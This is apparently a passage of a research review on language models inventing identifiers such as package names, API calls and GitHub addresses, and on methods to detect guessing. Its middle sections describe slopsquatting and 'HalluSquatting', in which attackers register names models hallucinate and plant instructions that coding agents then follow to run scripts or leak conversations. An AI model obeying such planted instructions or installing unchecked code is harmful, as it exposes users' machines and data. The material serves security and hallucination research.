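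Standard-library modules can distort the count even more. A model asked which packages its code needs may list math or json, which are not on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that counting such modules as invented raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. They argue that earlier evaluations made this mistake. If so, some older Python rates are too high. The mistake does not affect Churilov's rates, because he found no standard-library modules among his suspected inventions.

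Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, looked only at import lines, so they may also have mistaken some modules for packages. They tested 11 models in three languages and found invented packages in 0.22% to 46.15% of responses, depending on the model and language. Larger models and those with better HumanEval scores invented fewer. These rates are not comparable with a share of package names, because a response that lists ten packages has ten chances to include an invented one. One standard request asked for five libraries, which could lead a model to make up names to reach five.

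Automatic extraction can badly distort counts of invented package names. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that 22.23% of the package names in code written in the programming language Rust did not exist, with rates ranging from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus. (Rust programmers call packages crates.) But five of the ten most common "invented" names are standard Rust types with a stray letter t in front, probably left over from tab characters.

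The software treated the first part of any path in the code as a possible package name, but that part can also be a type name. Rust programmers write type names as joined, capitalized words and usually put hyphens in package names. Zheng and colleagues report that about a third of the invented names outside the standard library lacked a hyphen that a similar real package has. They attribute this to a habit of the models, but type names that the software converted to lower case would produce the same pattern. One of their examples looks like a placeholder for a type defined in the program itself.

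Such mistakes could also explain why model size made almost no difference in the Rust study. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was 20.41% with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.07% with 32 billion. Djire and colleagues asked directly for package names and found that Qwen's Rust rate fell from 63.1% with 1.5 billion parameters to 33.7% with 3 billion. The overall Rust figure of 22.23% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models invent packages.

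### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov's list of shared names became public by mistake on 30 April 2026, a day after he sent it privately to PyPI and the security company Socket. It stayed public until November, which let him test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented: one of the 104 on the public list and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. Churilov also compared the public names with names that four of the five models had invented, matching them by length and by how often they appeared. In this comparison, people had registered none of the 87 public names and 2 of the 101 others.

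Churilov detected no effect of publication, but the experiment was small and could reliably detect only a rise from about 1% to about 10.5% or more. Few people may have seen the list, since its archived copy had only 20 downloads. A list that circulated widely among attackers might have a larger effect.

Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. Of the 24 packages outside the public list, one contained malware and npm removed it. Another was empty, and its publisher said it was there to reserve the name. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. The one package from the public list was empty.

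The models also suggested at least 23 package names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malware until the registries removed it. Attackers and models may have arrived at the same names independently, because both tend to produce plausible names. The names may also have entered the training data through reports about the malware.

### How models arrive at invented names

Deleted packages explain few of the names that models invent. Spracklen and colleagues checked 76,489 invented Python package names and found that only 133 belonged to deleted packages. Confusion between languages explains more, since 8.7% of the names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because npm, the JavaScript package registry, had about 5.1 million packages.

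Some invented names closely resemble real ones. Researchers measure the resemblance by edit distance, the number of characters to add, delete or replace to reach the nearest real name. In the 2024 study, 13.4% of invented Python names were one or two edits from a real package, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. Close matches are more common among the 104 names that all five newer models invented. Fifty-four of these were one edit from a real package, and they accounted for 1,571 of the 2,699 times the models used a shared name.

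However, a small edit distance is weak evidence that a model misremembered a particular package. The registries hold so many packages that 81 of the 104 shared names lie within two edits of some package, which may have nothing to do with what the code needed.

Some of the invented package names that several models share probably come from module names. Tutorials often call a package by the name in its import line, and a model that learned from them may put that name in an install command. Churilov gives the example of @ember/service, a module in the website framework Ember. Programs import it by that name, and models also present it as a package to install, but Ember supplies it only inside its main package. The part before the slash is a *scope* belonging to the Ember organisation, so no outsider can register the name.

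Other inventions extend a real naming pattern. When Churilov asked for code to monitor a server, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly named @opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http but also named @opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger, which does not exist. Both names consist of "exporter", a type of data, and a format or destination. Jaeger is a real monitoring tool, so someone who knew the pattern could easily have made the same guess. Only the owner of the @opentelemetry scope could publish a package under the invented name.

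These inventions look like reasonable inferences from patterns in real names, which fits the evidence that they often have high probability. When Djire and colleagues made their small models always choose the most probable token, the average rate of invention fell only from 29.7% to 25.6%. Opaque codes don't have such patterns for a model to extend.

Models also invent more names when the packages and topics are rarer in their training data. Spracklen and colleagues built separate sets of requests for topics and packages popular in 2023 and for those popular in earlier years. All 16 models invented Python names more often for the 2023 set, partly because some of the material was newer than their training data. The five models tested in 2026 came out much later, so that doesn't explain why they also invented names more often for the 2023 sets. Their rates were 5.44% against 4.79% for requests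 based on package descriptions and 3.10% against 2.28% for Stack Overflow questions. Packages and topics that became popular later have probably left less text to learn from.

### API methods and endpoints

A model can name the right package and still call a function that the package does not contain. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions or web addresses through which one program uses another. API names usually consist of ordinary words, so researchers can use them to test whether a meaningful name helps a model avoid errors when it has seldom seen that name.

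*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 622 Python tasks that used Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Each task gave the start of a program and a comment describing what to do next, and the model had to write the API call. The researchers counted how often each function's name appeared in relevant files in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code for training models. A call was valid if it fitted the function's documentation.

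| Model | Over 100 appearances: valid calls | 11–100 appearances: valid calls | 0–10 appearances: valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |

All 12 models in the study did worse on rarer functions. The smallest models came close to GPT-4o on common functions but fell far behind on rare ones, which suggests that much of the benefit of a larger model is better recall of things that appeared rarely in its training data.

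The invalid calls include calls to functions that do not exist and calls to real functions with the wrong arguments (the values that a program passes to a function). Giving StarCoder2 3B the name of the correct function raised its share of valid calls only from 41.8% to 52.7%. Adding a list of the function's arguments raised it to 86.8%. Many of its errors therefore probably concerned the arguments, and the share of invented names must be well below the share of invalid calls. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the difference between common and rare functions is a better guide to current models than the rates.

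Functions that exist only inside one company's software are an extreme case of rarity. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) reports a test on a Huawei project in which four small code models invented 12.75% of calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. The test used only 100 calls of each kind, but the gap is large. Programmers normally give functions descriptive names, so the result suggests that a meaningful name helps little if a model has never seen it.

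Web endpoints can also follow any of several conventions. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) found that models seemed to have learned many endpoints and argument names but often could not combine them into a call that met the specification and completed the task. They also invented many endpoints and arguments.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) reports that the share of invented endpoints in its real-world tasks ranged from 0% to 44%, depending on the model and the counting method. The figures move in steps of about 3.6 percentage points, which implies about 28 tasks, so small differences between models mean little. One model's rate was 4% by one count and 25% by the other, probably because one of the counts left out most of its answers. The results do not separate common endpoints from rare ones, so the clearest evidence on rarity still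 comes from the cloud functions.

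## How a wrong identifier becomes an attack

Most wrong identifiers lead to an error message, a missing page or something unrelated. An attacker can exploit one only if four conditions hold:

- Anyone can register the identifier.
- Models produce it predictably enough for an attacker to register it in advance.
- A user or an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other tools) acts on it without checking.
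- Acting on it runs code or loads instructions.

### Which identifiers an attacker can claim

| Identifier that a model invents | Who can register it | What following it normally does |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | The holder of its prefix | Opens a page about a paper |
| CAS number | Only CAS, which assigns numbers in sequence | Finds a substance in a catalogue |
| Web address on an existing site | The site's owner | Opens a page, which an agent may read |
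| Web address on an unregistered domain | Anyone | Opens a page, which an agent may read |
| Package name | Anyone, except inside another owner's npm scope | Installs code |
| GitHub address with an existing owner | That owner | Copies files, which an agent may read and run |
| GitHub address with an unused owner name | Anyone | Copies files, which an agent may read and run |

Outsiders can't register most of the DOIs that models invent, because models usually give a known publisher's prefix. They can't claim a particular CAS number either. A wrong CAS number could lead someone to buy the wrong chemical, but an attacker can't arrange this through the registry.

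For web addresses, the risk depends on which part is wrong. If a model invents a page on a real site, only the site's owner can put anything there. If it invents the domain, the name of the site itself, anyone can buy it and publish a page there. An agent that opens the page may treat its text as instructions, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that coding agents now do their own web research and send requests to addresses that models supply.

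Packages are more dangerous because they contain code. Koi Security explains that when npm installs a package, it can run scripts from that package and its dependencies. Code that doesn't run during installation can still run when a program imports the package.

Models do worst on opaque codes, but these are among the least useful identifiers to attackers because a central body usually assigns them. Registries where users choose their own names mostly hold meaningful names, which an attacker can also guess.

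Invented package names are often predictable. When Spracklen and colleagues tried to reproduce some of them, 58% came back more than once in ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Package hallucination*. An attacker could find such names by asking a model common programming questions and checking which of the packages it suggests are missing from the registry.

Users get little warning once an attacker has registered a name. The npx command, which downloads and runs an npm package in one step, asks for confirmation first. But Charlie Eriksen points out in *npx Confusion* that the prompt doesn't show who published the package or when, and that most people simply accept.

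### Slopsquatting and older attacks

Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, suggested the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025. "Slop" is slang for poor AI output, and "squatting" means taking a name that someone else is likely to want. The term came out of a conversation about registries' records of failed requests. Those records show which missing packages people try to install, so they could help a registry find names at risk, but they would be equally useful to an attacker.

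*Typosquatting* is the older practice of registering likely misspellings. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, gives the example of a developer who knows the name of lodash, a popular JavaScript package, but types "lodahs" when trying to install it. In slopsquatting, the mistake is in the model's answer, and the developer may copy the name perfectly.

Churchill argues that an invented name has no real counterpart for a similarity check to flag, which is true of many invented names but not all. Eriksen reports that npm refused to let him register several names because they were too close to existing packages. In Churilov's study, many of the names that all five models invented were one edit away from a real package, so a similarity check might stop some slopsquatting too.

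*Dependency confusion* exploits the installer's choice between two registries. Many companies keep private packages on an internal registry and also use a public one. If an attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a private one and a higher version number, a badly configured installer may install the attacker's package. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan reported that he had used this method to run code at more than 35 companies.

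Criminals have also used dependency confusion. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described 33 malicious npm packages that relied on it. The packages ran hidden code during installation to collect details of developers' machines, and their operators could start further attacks from a server.

The three attacks can overlap. A model might invent a name that a company happens to use privately, or repeat one from leaked code. A single public registration of that name could then affect both developers inside the company and anyone else who received the same suggestion.

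### Researchers' demonstrations

Researchers showed that the attack could work before it had a name. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported that ChatGPT recommended nonexistent packages whose names an attacker could register. In 2024 he published a harmless package under one such name, huggingface-cli, and found that the instructions for one of Alibaba's public projects included installing it. The security company Aikido considers Alibaba lucky that Lanyado registered the name before an attacker did. The wrong name is understandable because huggingface-cli was a real command supplied by a package with a different name.

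A single invented package name can spread without an attacker, as react-codeshift did. Eriksen, who works at Aikido, had been searching GitHub for npx commands that called packages nobody had published. When he registered react-codeshift on 14 January 2026, 237 GitHub projects already referred to it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he traces all of these references to one project.

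In October 2025 that project added 47 *skills*, files of written instructions that agents load for particular tasks. A language model had generated the skills, and at least two included instructions to run react-codeshift, which looks like a blend of the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. About 100 of the projects were direct copies that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

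A newly published npm package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from security scanners and services that copy the registry. Eriksen says downloads of an unused package then stop. Downloads of react-codeshift continued at one to four a day, totaling 12 over the next five days. He attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, but a person following the same instructions would produce the same download counts.

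Nobody was harmed, and the package is now an empty placeholder. The case also shows that an attacker does not always need to predict a model's answers. A model had written the name into a public file, and people had copied it, so anyone could have found it by searching. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, a Chinese-language article on AI and software attacks, overstates the case by saying that 237 projects automatically downloaded the package. Eriksen found only that 237 projects mentioned it.

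### Wrong names in documentation

People also write commands for packages that don't exist. Eriksen began his research in July 2025 after he found such a command in the official instructions for a database tool. He and his colleagues then searched the whole npm registry for similar cases and registered 128 of the missing names. By January 2026 these packages had received 121,539 downloads, an average of 3,903 a week.

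Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. Each was close to a real tool's name but was not the name of its npm package. For example, the testing tool Cucumber supplies a command called cucumber-js, but its package is @cucumber/cucumber. Developers make this mistake for the same reason they install sklearn instead of scikit-learn.

The total includes some automatic downloads, particularly after Eriksen registered most of the names in January. But scanners alone can't account for the 48,356 downloads of the most popular name. On this evidence, ordinary documentation errors have led far more people to unclaimed names than the one invented name in the skills did.

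In August 2026, Israeli researchers reported a similar problem in files called llms.txt and llms-full.txt, which websites publish to help AI agents read their content. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes the main figures. The researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies, and found 8,265 such files. On 120 sites, about 2% of the domains, a file pointed to a package or domain that nobody had registered.

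The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, a machine at a Fortune 500 company responded within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

In these cases, the agents correctly copied the names from incorrect documentation. A model may have written some of that documentation, but TechRadar also lists human error, copying mistakes and packages that had changed names or been abandoned as causes. A model that never invented a name would still install these packages if it followed the documentation.

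### Evidence of criminal use

Reports of criminal slopsquatting are common, but the evidence for the method is usually how the package names look. In October 2025, for example, Koi Security reported a campaign known as PhantomRaven, in which 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 total installs collected information about developers and their systems. The packages looked harmless because they fetched the code that did this from an outside server during installation.

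Koi Security stated that the names of the PhantomRaven packages exploited hallucinations. One example was unused-imports, which resembles the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports. However, Koi Security didn't show a model suggesting the shorter name. People may also shorten it themselves, because ESLint, the code-checking tool that uses the package, lets them leave out "eslint-plugin-" in its settings. Koi Security also found packages that listed PhantomRaven packages as dependencies and concluded that their developers had followed AI recommendations, but a dependency alone can't show where a developer found the name.

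The install figure is also weak evidence of harm. It averages about 680 installs per package, and at Eriksen's rate of 60 to 100 automatic downloads per release, a package with seven to eleven releases could reach that number without any person installing it.

Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, linked a further 88 packages to the same operator. They also called the method slopsquatting, but said that some of the names relied on developers leaving out the first part of a real package's name. They argued that the packages collected too much data and disclosed too little to be legitimate research. The operator later told them that the packages were security research, meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj then softened their article and noted that no passwords or other secrets appeared to have been taken. PhantomRaven is therefore weak evidence that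 criminals exploit invented names.

OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a clearly malicious campaign in August 2026, in which packages installed remote-control and data-stealing software on Windows, macOS and Linux. OpenSourceMalware eventually tracked 788 of them. The packages ran their code when a program imported them, not through installation scripts, which npm no longer runs by default.

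The link to language models is much less clear. Loupia (2026) states it as fact in the headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. But Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said only that the packages "appear to use" either slopsquatted names or randomly generated misspellings.

Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* does not mention hallucination. It found that the attacker built many package names by combining recurring terms, such as "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words. One name includes Dolyame, a Russian instalment-payment service. Many packages had version numbers beginning with 35, and the malware contained addresses belonging to Russian financial companies. These details fit dependency confusion at least as well as slopsquatting, since high version numbers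 and company-specific names are typical of dependency confusion.

Churchill reports a closer match at the software company Softjourn. A coding agent recommended a package that an attacker had registered under an invented name. The engineer checked it by hand, as a company rule required, saw that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it. The account is second-hand and does not name the package, so outsiders can't confirm it.

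Churilov's registry checks provide firmer evidence for part of the chain. People later registered a few of the invented names, and one of those led to malware. It is unknown whether the attacker chose that name because models suggest it, or whether anyone installed the package on a model's advice. No public case establishes both points.

Attackers can also influence models without relying on invented names. 張 describes PromptMink, a North Korean campaign that published malicious packages with persuasive documentation so that models would recommend them. The packages the models named existed, so an existence check would have passed them.

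### Wrong repository owners

In July 2026 Spira and colleagues tested whether the same kind of attack works on GitHub projects, or repositories. In their version, called *HalluSquatting*, the attacker registers an address that models wrongly give for a popular project and puts instructions for AI agents there. HalluSquatting targets the assistant itself while it works, whereas slopsquatting usually targets the software a developer is building.

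The researchers compared ten trending GitHub projects from 2025 with five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018. They gave six models only each project's name and asked for a command to *clone* it (download a copy). Each model received each request 100 times, for 9,000 requests in total. The models had no search tool, so they had to supply the owner's name from memory.

| Model | Wrong owner, recent projects | Wrong owner, old projects |
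|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average | 92.4% | 0.9% |

Spira and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, because models can't remember a project that appeared after their training ended. That must explain much of it, but the old projects were also far more famous. Each had more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while the recent ones had between about 8,000 and 51,000. The study can't separate the effect of age from that of exposure, or show how models would do on an obscure project from 2015.

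A meaningful name may sometimes help a model identify the owner of a new project. VoxCPM belongs to OpenBMB, which had already released the MiniCPM models. Opus 4.5 named the right owner for VoxCPM 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 45%, although both failed on most of the other recent projects. They may have inferred the owner from "CPM".

Only some wrong addresses are useful to an attacker. For recent projects, 27% of answers gave an owner name that nobody had registered on GitHub and that an attacker could therefore claim, ranging from 2.8% to 58% across projects. Another 34% to 64%, depending on the model, named an existing account unrelated to the project. An attacker can't register those addresses, though a user might still download the wrong code from one. In up to 12% of a model's answers, the owner was a placeholder such as "username", which a careful reader would notice.

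The wrong answers were often predictable. Models often gave the project's name as the owner's name, which was the most common wrong answer for 15 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project. In 26 combinations, one answer made up more than half of the responses. Some models were much less consistent, with up to 91 different answers for one project. For all ten recent projects, at least one of the ten most common answers across the six models was available to register.

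### The effect of web search

Coding assistants can look up a project before downloading it, but many do so only some of the time. When the researchers asked assistants to clone the same projects, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, searched in about 15% of its 500 runs on recent projects. It gave a usable address in 57% of runs, and 82% of those addresses were wrong.

Cursor CLI, another command-line assistant, did much better with most models. With four of its six models, it searched in 59% to 99% of runs and gave the wrong address in 1.5% to 8% of cases. Opus 4.5 made no errors in the 155 runs that produced a usable address. Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs. It gave the right address every time it searched and the wrong one every other time, for an overall error rate of 71.5%.

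The researchers then varied the wording of the request across three models and five projects in Cursor CLI. Of 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced a usable address.

| | Correct address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| After a web search | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Without a web search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

Searching very probably reduced the models' errors. When told directly to clone a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and was wrong 12% of the time. When asked to print a command for cloning the same projects, it searched 2% of the time and was wrong 98% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 searched more when asked to print the command, and its error rate fell from 79% to 50%. The models chose for themselves whether to search, so they might in principle have searched more often for projects that were easier to find, but that is unlikely to explain these differences because the projects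 were the same under both wordings.

Searching did not always produce the right address. One project shared its name with others, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the wrong address for it in 55% of runs despite searching every time.

### From a wrong address to a compromised assistant

Spira and colleagues tested the whole attack on librepods, a popular project that lets people use Apple's earphones with other companies' devices. They registered the wrong address that models gave most often and put a harmless copy of the project there. They added the harmful instructions only on their own test machines. The instructions led an assistant either to run a script or to send its conversation to the researchers.

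The researchers tested six coding assistants, with 20 trials for each version of the attack. The assistants downloaded the false project in 35% to 100% of trials, and the whole attack succeeded in 20% to 65%. Some assistants read the project's introductory file right after downloading it and followed its instructions. Others did so only after the user asked an ordinary question, such as how to run the project. None refused because of the files' contents. In this part of the study, the researchers used only one project, which they chose after confirming that models got its owner wrong, so the success rates don't apply to GitHub projects in general.

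The researchers also tested personal assistants that install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace with more than 56,000 skills. Each skill has a display name and a separate unique identifier. Users know the display name, so the assistant has to work out the identifier.

In 140 trials with 14 skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an unregistered identifier 127 times (90.7%). For one skill with 212,000 installs, four models never found the right identifier in 40 attempts and gave the same unregistered one 38 times. The researchers picked the 14 skills because their names seemed likely to cause confusion, so 90.7% is not an estimate for the whole marketplace.

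These errors had a different cause from the errors in GitHub owners. The models often dropped a word from the display name or hyphenated the whole name to make an identifier. Spira and colleagues suggest that the models dropped "skill" because the marketplace's instructions repeat it so often that it looks like filler. For three skills with Chinese documentation, an English search did not list the correct skill among the first ten results, so searching could not correct the mistake.

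Once an assistant had installed a skill with harmful instructions, it usually followed them. When installation and the later steps are counted together, the attack captured the user's conversations in 96% of trials and gave the researchers control of the machine's command line in 84%. Only GPT-5.4 fully inspected a skill's files before running them, and it sometimes refused.

The study tested 16 GitHub projects and 14 skills, using models that newer ones have since replaced. A newer model may know the projects trending in 2025, but it will have the same difficulty with projects that appear after its training. The researchers never uploaded harmful content, so they did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have detected and removed it.

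Most of the companies they contacted did not consider the problem a flaw in their own products. GitHub replied that people are supposed to be able to create projects under available names, and attributed the risk to models and the assistants that rely on them. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic ruled the reports outside the scope of their bug bounty programmes. Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline, which makes one of the coding assistants, said it would consider adding warnings. ClawHub said its security reviews would make an attack harder than just registering a name, but that it was considering reserving the identifiers most at risk.

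## Whether models can tell they are guessing, and whether they abstain

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model never declined to answer, even though the different dates showed that it was guessing.

To abstain when it should, a model needs an internal signal that separates recall from guessing, the ability to report that signal, and a tendency to act on it by declining to answer or leaving out the identifier. A model can have the signal and still guess, as this one seems to have done. Changing how developers reward answers might fix that, but it can't help where the signal is missing.

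### Token probabilities

The easiest signal of guessing to obtain is the set of probabilities a model computes as it writes. The probability of a whole identifier is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives nearly all the probability to HP:000 as the start of a phenotype code, but spreads it evenly over every possible set of last four digits. Any code it writes then has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a program could flag it as a guess. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and rises as more tokens become plausible.

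Averaging entropy over tokens can hide a guess. Suppose a DOI takes twelve tokens and the model is certain of ten, because they belong to a familiar prefix. If the model considers 1,000 three-digit groups equally likely for each of the other two, those tokens have about 10 bits of entropy each, but the average over the DOI is only 1.7 bits. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes a score that combines the average with the maximum. On eight question-answering benchmarks, the score detected false answers about as well as methods that generate many answers, though those benchmarks did not focus on identifiers.

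Invented package names should be harder to catch this way, because common words in a familiar order are probable whether or not the package exists. Spracklen and colleagues found that a model often gives an invented name the highest probability. That probability may still be low in absolute terms, so the signal still has some use, but it is weaker than for random digits.

### Agreement between repeated answers

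Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how tokens are picked, and check whether the answers agree. Researchers group answers that mean the same thing and compute the *semantic entropy*, which is the entropy over those groups. It is zero if ten answers are identical and about 3.3 bits if all ten are different. Grouping is easy for identifiers, because two DOIs are either the same or not.

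The method should work well when a model guesses random digits, since the same guess will rarely come up twice. It fails when a model invents the same thing every time, as happened with 43% of the requests that researchers repeated in the 2024 package study.

The same problem occurs with ordinary questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain.

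### Follow-up questions about a reference

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether questioning a model could reveal which references it had made up. They asked six models for five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a web search for the exact wording found it. GPT-4 made up 46.8% of its titles, the lowest rate of the six.

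The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in new sessions. For the *direct* question, they asked whether the paper existed, ten times in each of three wordings, and recorded how often the model said yes. For the *indirect* question, they asked three times who wrote the paper and had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, where separate witnesses can easily agree on "yes" but struggle to invent the same details.

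Researchers compare such methods by their AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For GPT-4, the best direct question scored 0.887 and the indirect question scored 0.878. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining both kinds gave the best result for every model. Neither kind worked well on the smallest Llama model.

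The indirect question failed when an invented title suggested an obvious author. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors.

These models are long out of date, and the study tested titles rather than identifiers. Reversing the method by asking which paper a DOI belongs to would probably work badly, because models are much worse at identifying what a code refers to than at supplying the code. GPT-4o would have failed such a check even on most of the phenotype codes it got right. Asking for the DOI several times and comparing the answers makes more sense.

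### Classifiers on internal activations

Researchers can also look for the signal inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from these numbers whether the text is true. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

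Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Some of the prompts were designed to elicit references, and some were about court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each item as supported or not. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model scored 0.90. Token entropy and semantic entropy both scored about 0.71. On short quiz answers, the gap between the probes and entropy was much smaller, and for Llama 3.1 8B entropy did slightly better than the simple probe. Giving a single DOI is closer to answering a quiz question than to writing a long answer.

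The labels limit how far one can trust these scores. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Two studies from 2026 tested probes on references. In one, *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each field of references written by Qwen2.5-32B. The DOI probe scored about 0.88, while the others peaked at 0.94 for authors, 0.89 for titles, and about 0.83 for journals and years. But a probe trained on one field scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is close to chance, so a probe that detects wrong titles is almost useless for detecting wrong DOIs.

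The DOI score may mean less than it seems to, because the checking software looked papers up by DOI when a reference included one, and may have counted a DOI as correct merely because it existed. That would explain why Qwen2.5-32B appeared to get more DOIs right than titles (53.5% versus 40.2%) when asked for 15 references. If so, the DOI probe learned to detect DOIs that don't exist, but not real DOIs that belong to other papers.

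*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared two probes on citations by Tülu 3 8B, an open model. The first, trained on about 4,000 general statements, half of them false, scored 0.947 on similar statements but 0.434 on citations, no better than probes trained on scrambled labels. The second, trained on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. Question difficulty explained almost none of this, at least by a crude measure.

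These results show that activations contain information about whether a citation is false, but not that the model is aware of guessing. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe attached to one model could detect invented content in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's. When the text comes from another model, the probe can't be detecting that model's uncertainty, because it has no access to that model's activations. The model it is attached to may be comparing the text with what it has learned, or the probe may be detecting features that invented text tends to share. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a similar problem in HaluEval, a common benchmark, where detectors can succeed by relying on cues in the wording.

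### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested all these kinds of signal on errors that a model repeats. They took each model's most probable answer to a question and generated 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. The table gives the range of AUC scores for four models on two sets of quiz questions.

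| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

When errors varied, agreement was the best of the signals that needed no training, but it was the worst of them when errors repeated. Probes also did worse on repeated errors, which suggests that some of these errors look much like knowledge even inside the model. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones or slightly more.

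A second model helps catch repeated errors because different models tend to repeat different ones. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same one only 9.6% of the time. Invented package names may overlap more, since the five models in Churilov's test had many in common. A second model would catch many invented packages but could miss some of the names most useful to an attacker.

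### Why a model guesses anyway

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers select and train them with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true even of a random seven-digit code, which has one chance in ten million of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

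They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 20% sure of a DOI can expect 0.2 − 0.8×9 = −7 points if it answers, so it should abstain.

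| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the cost for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

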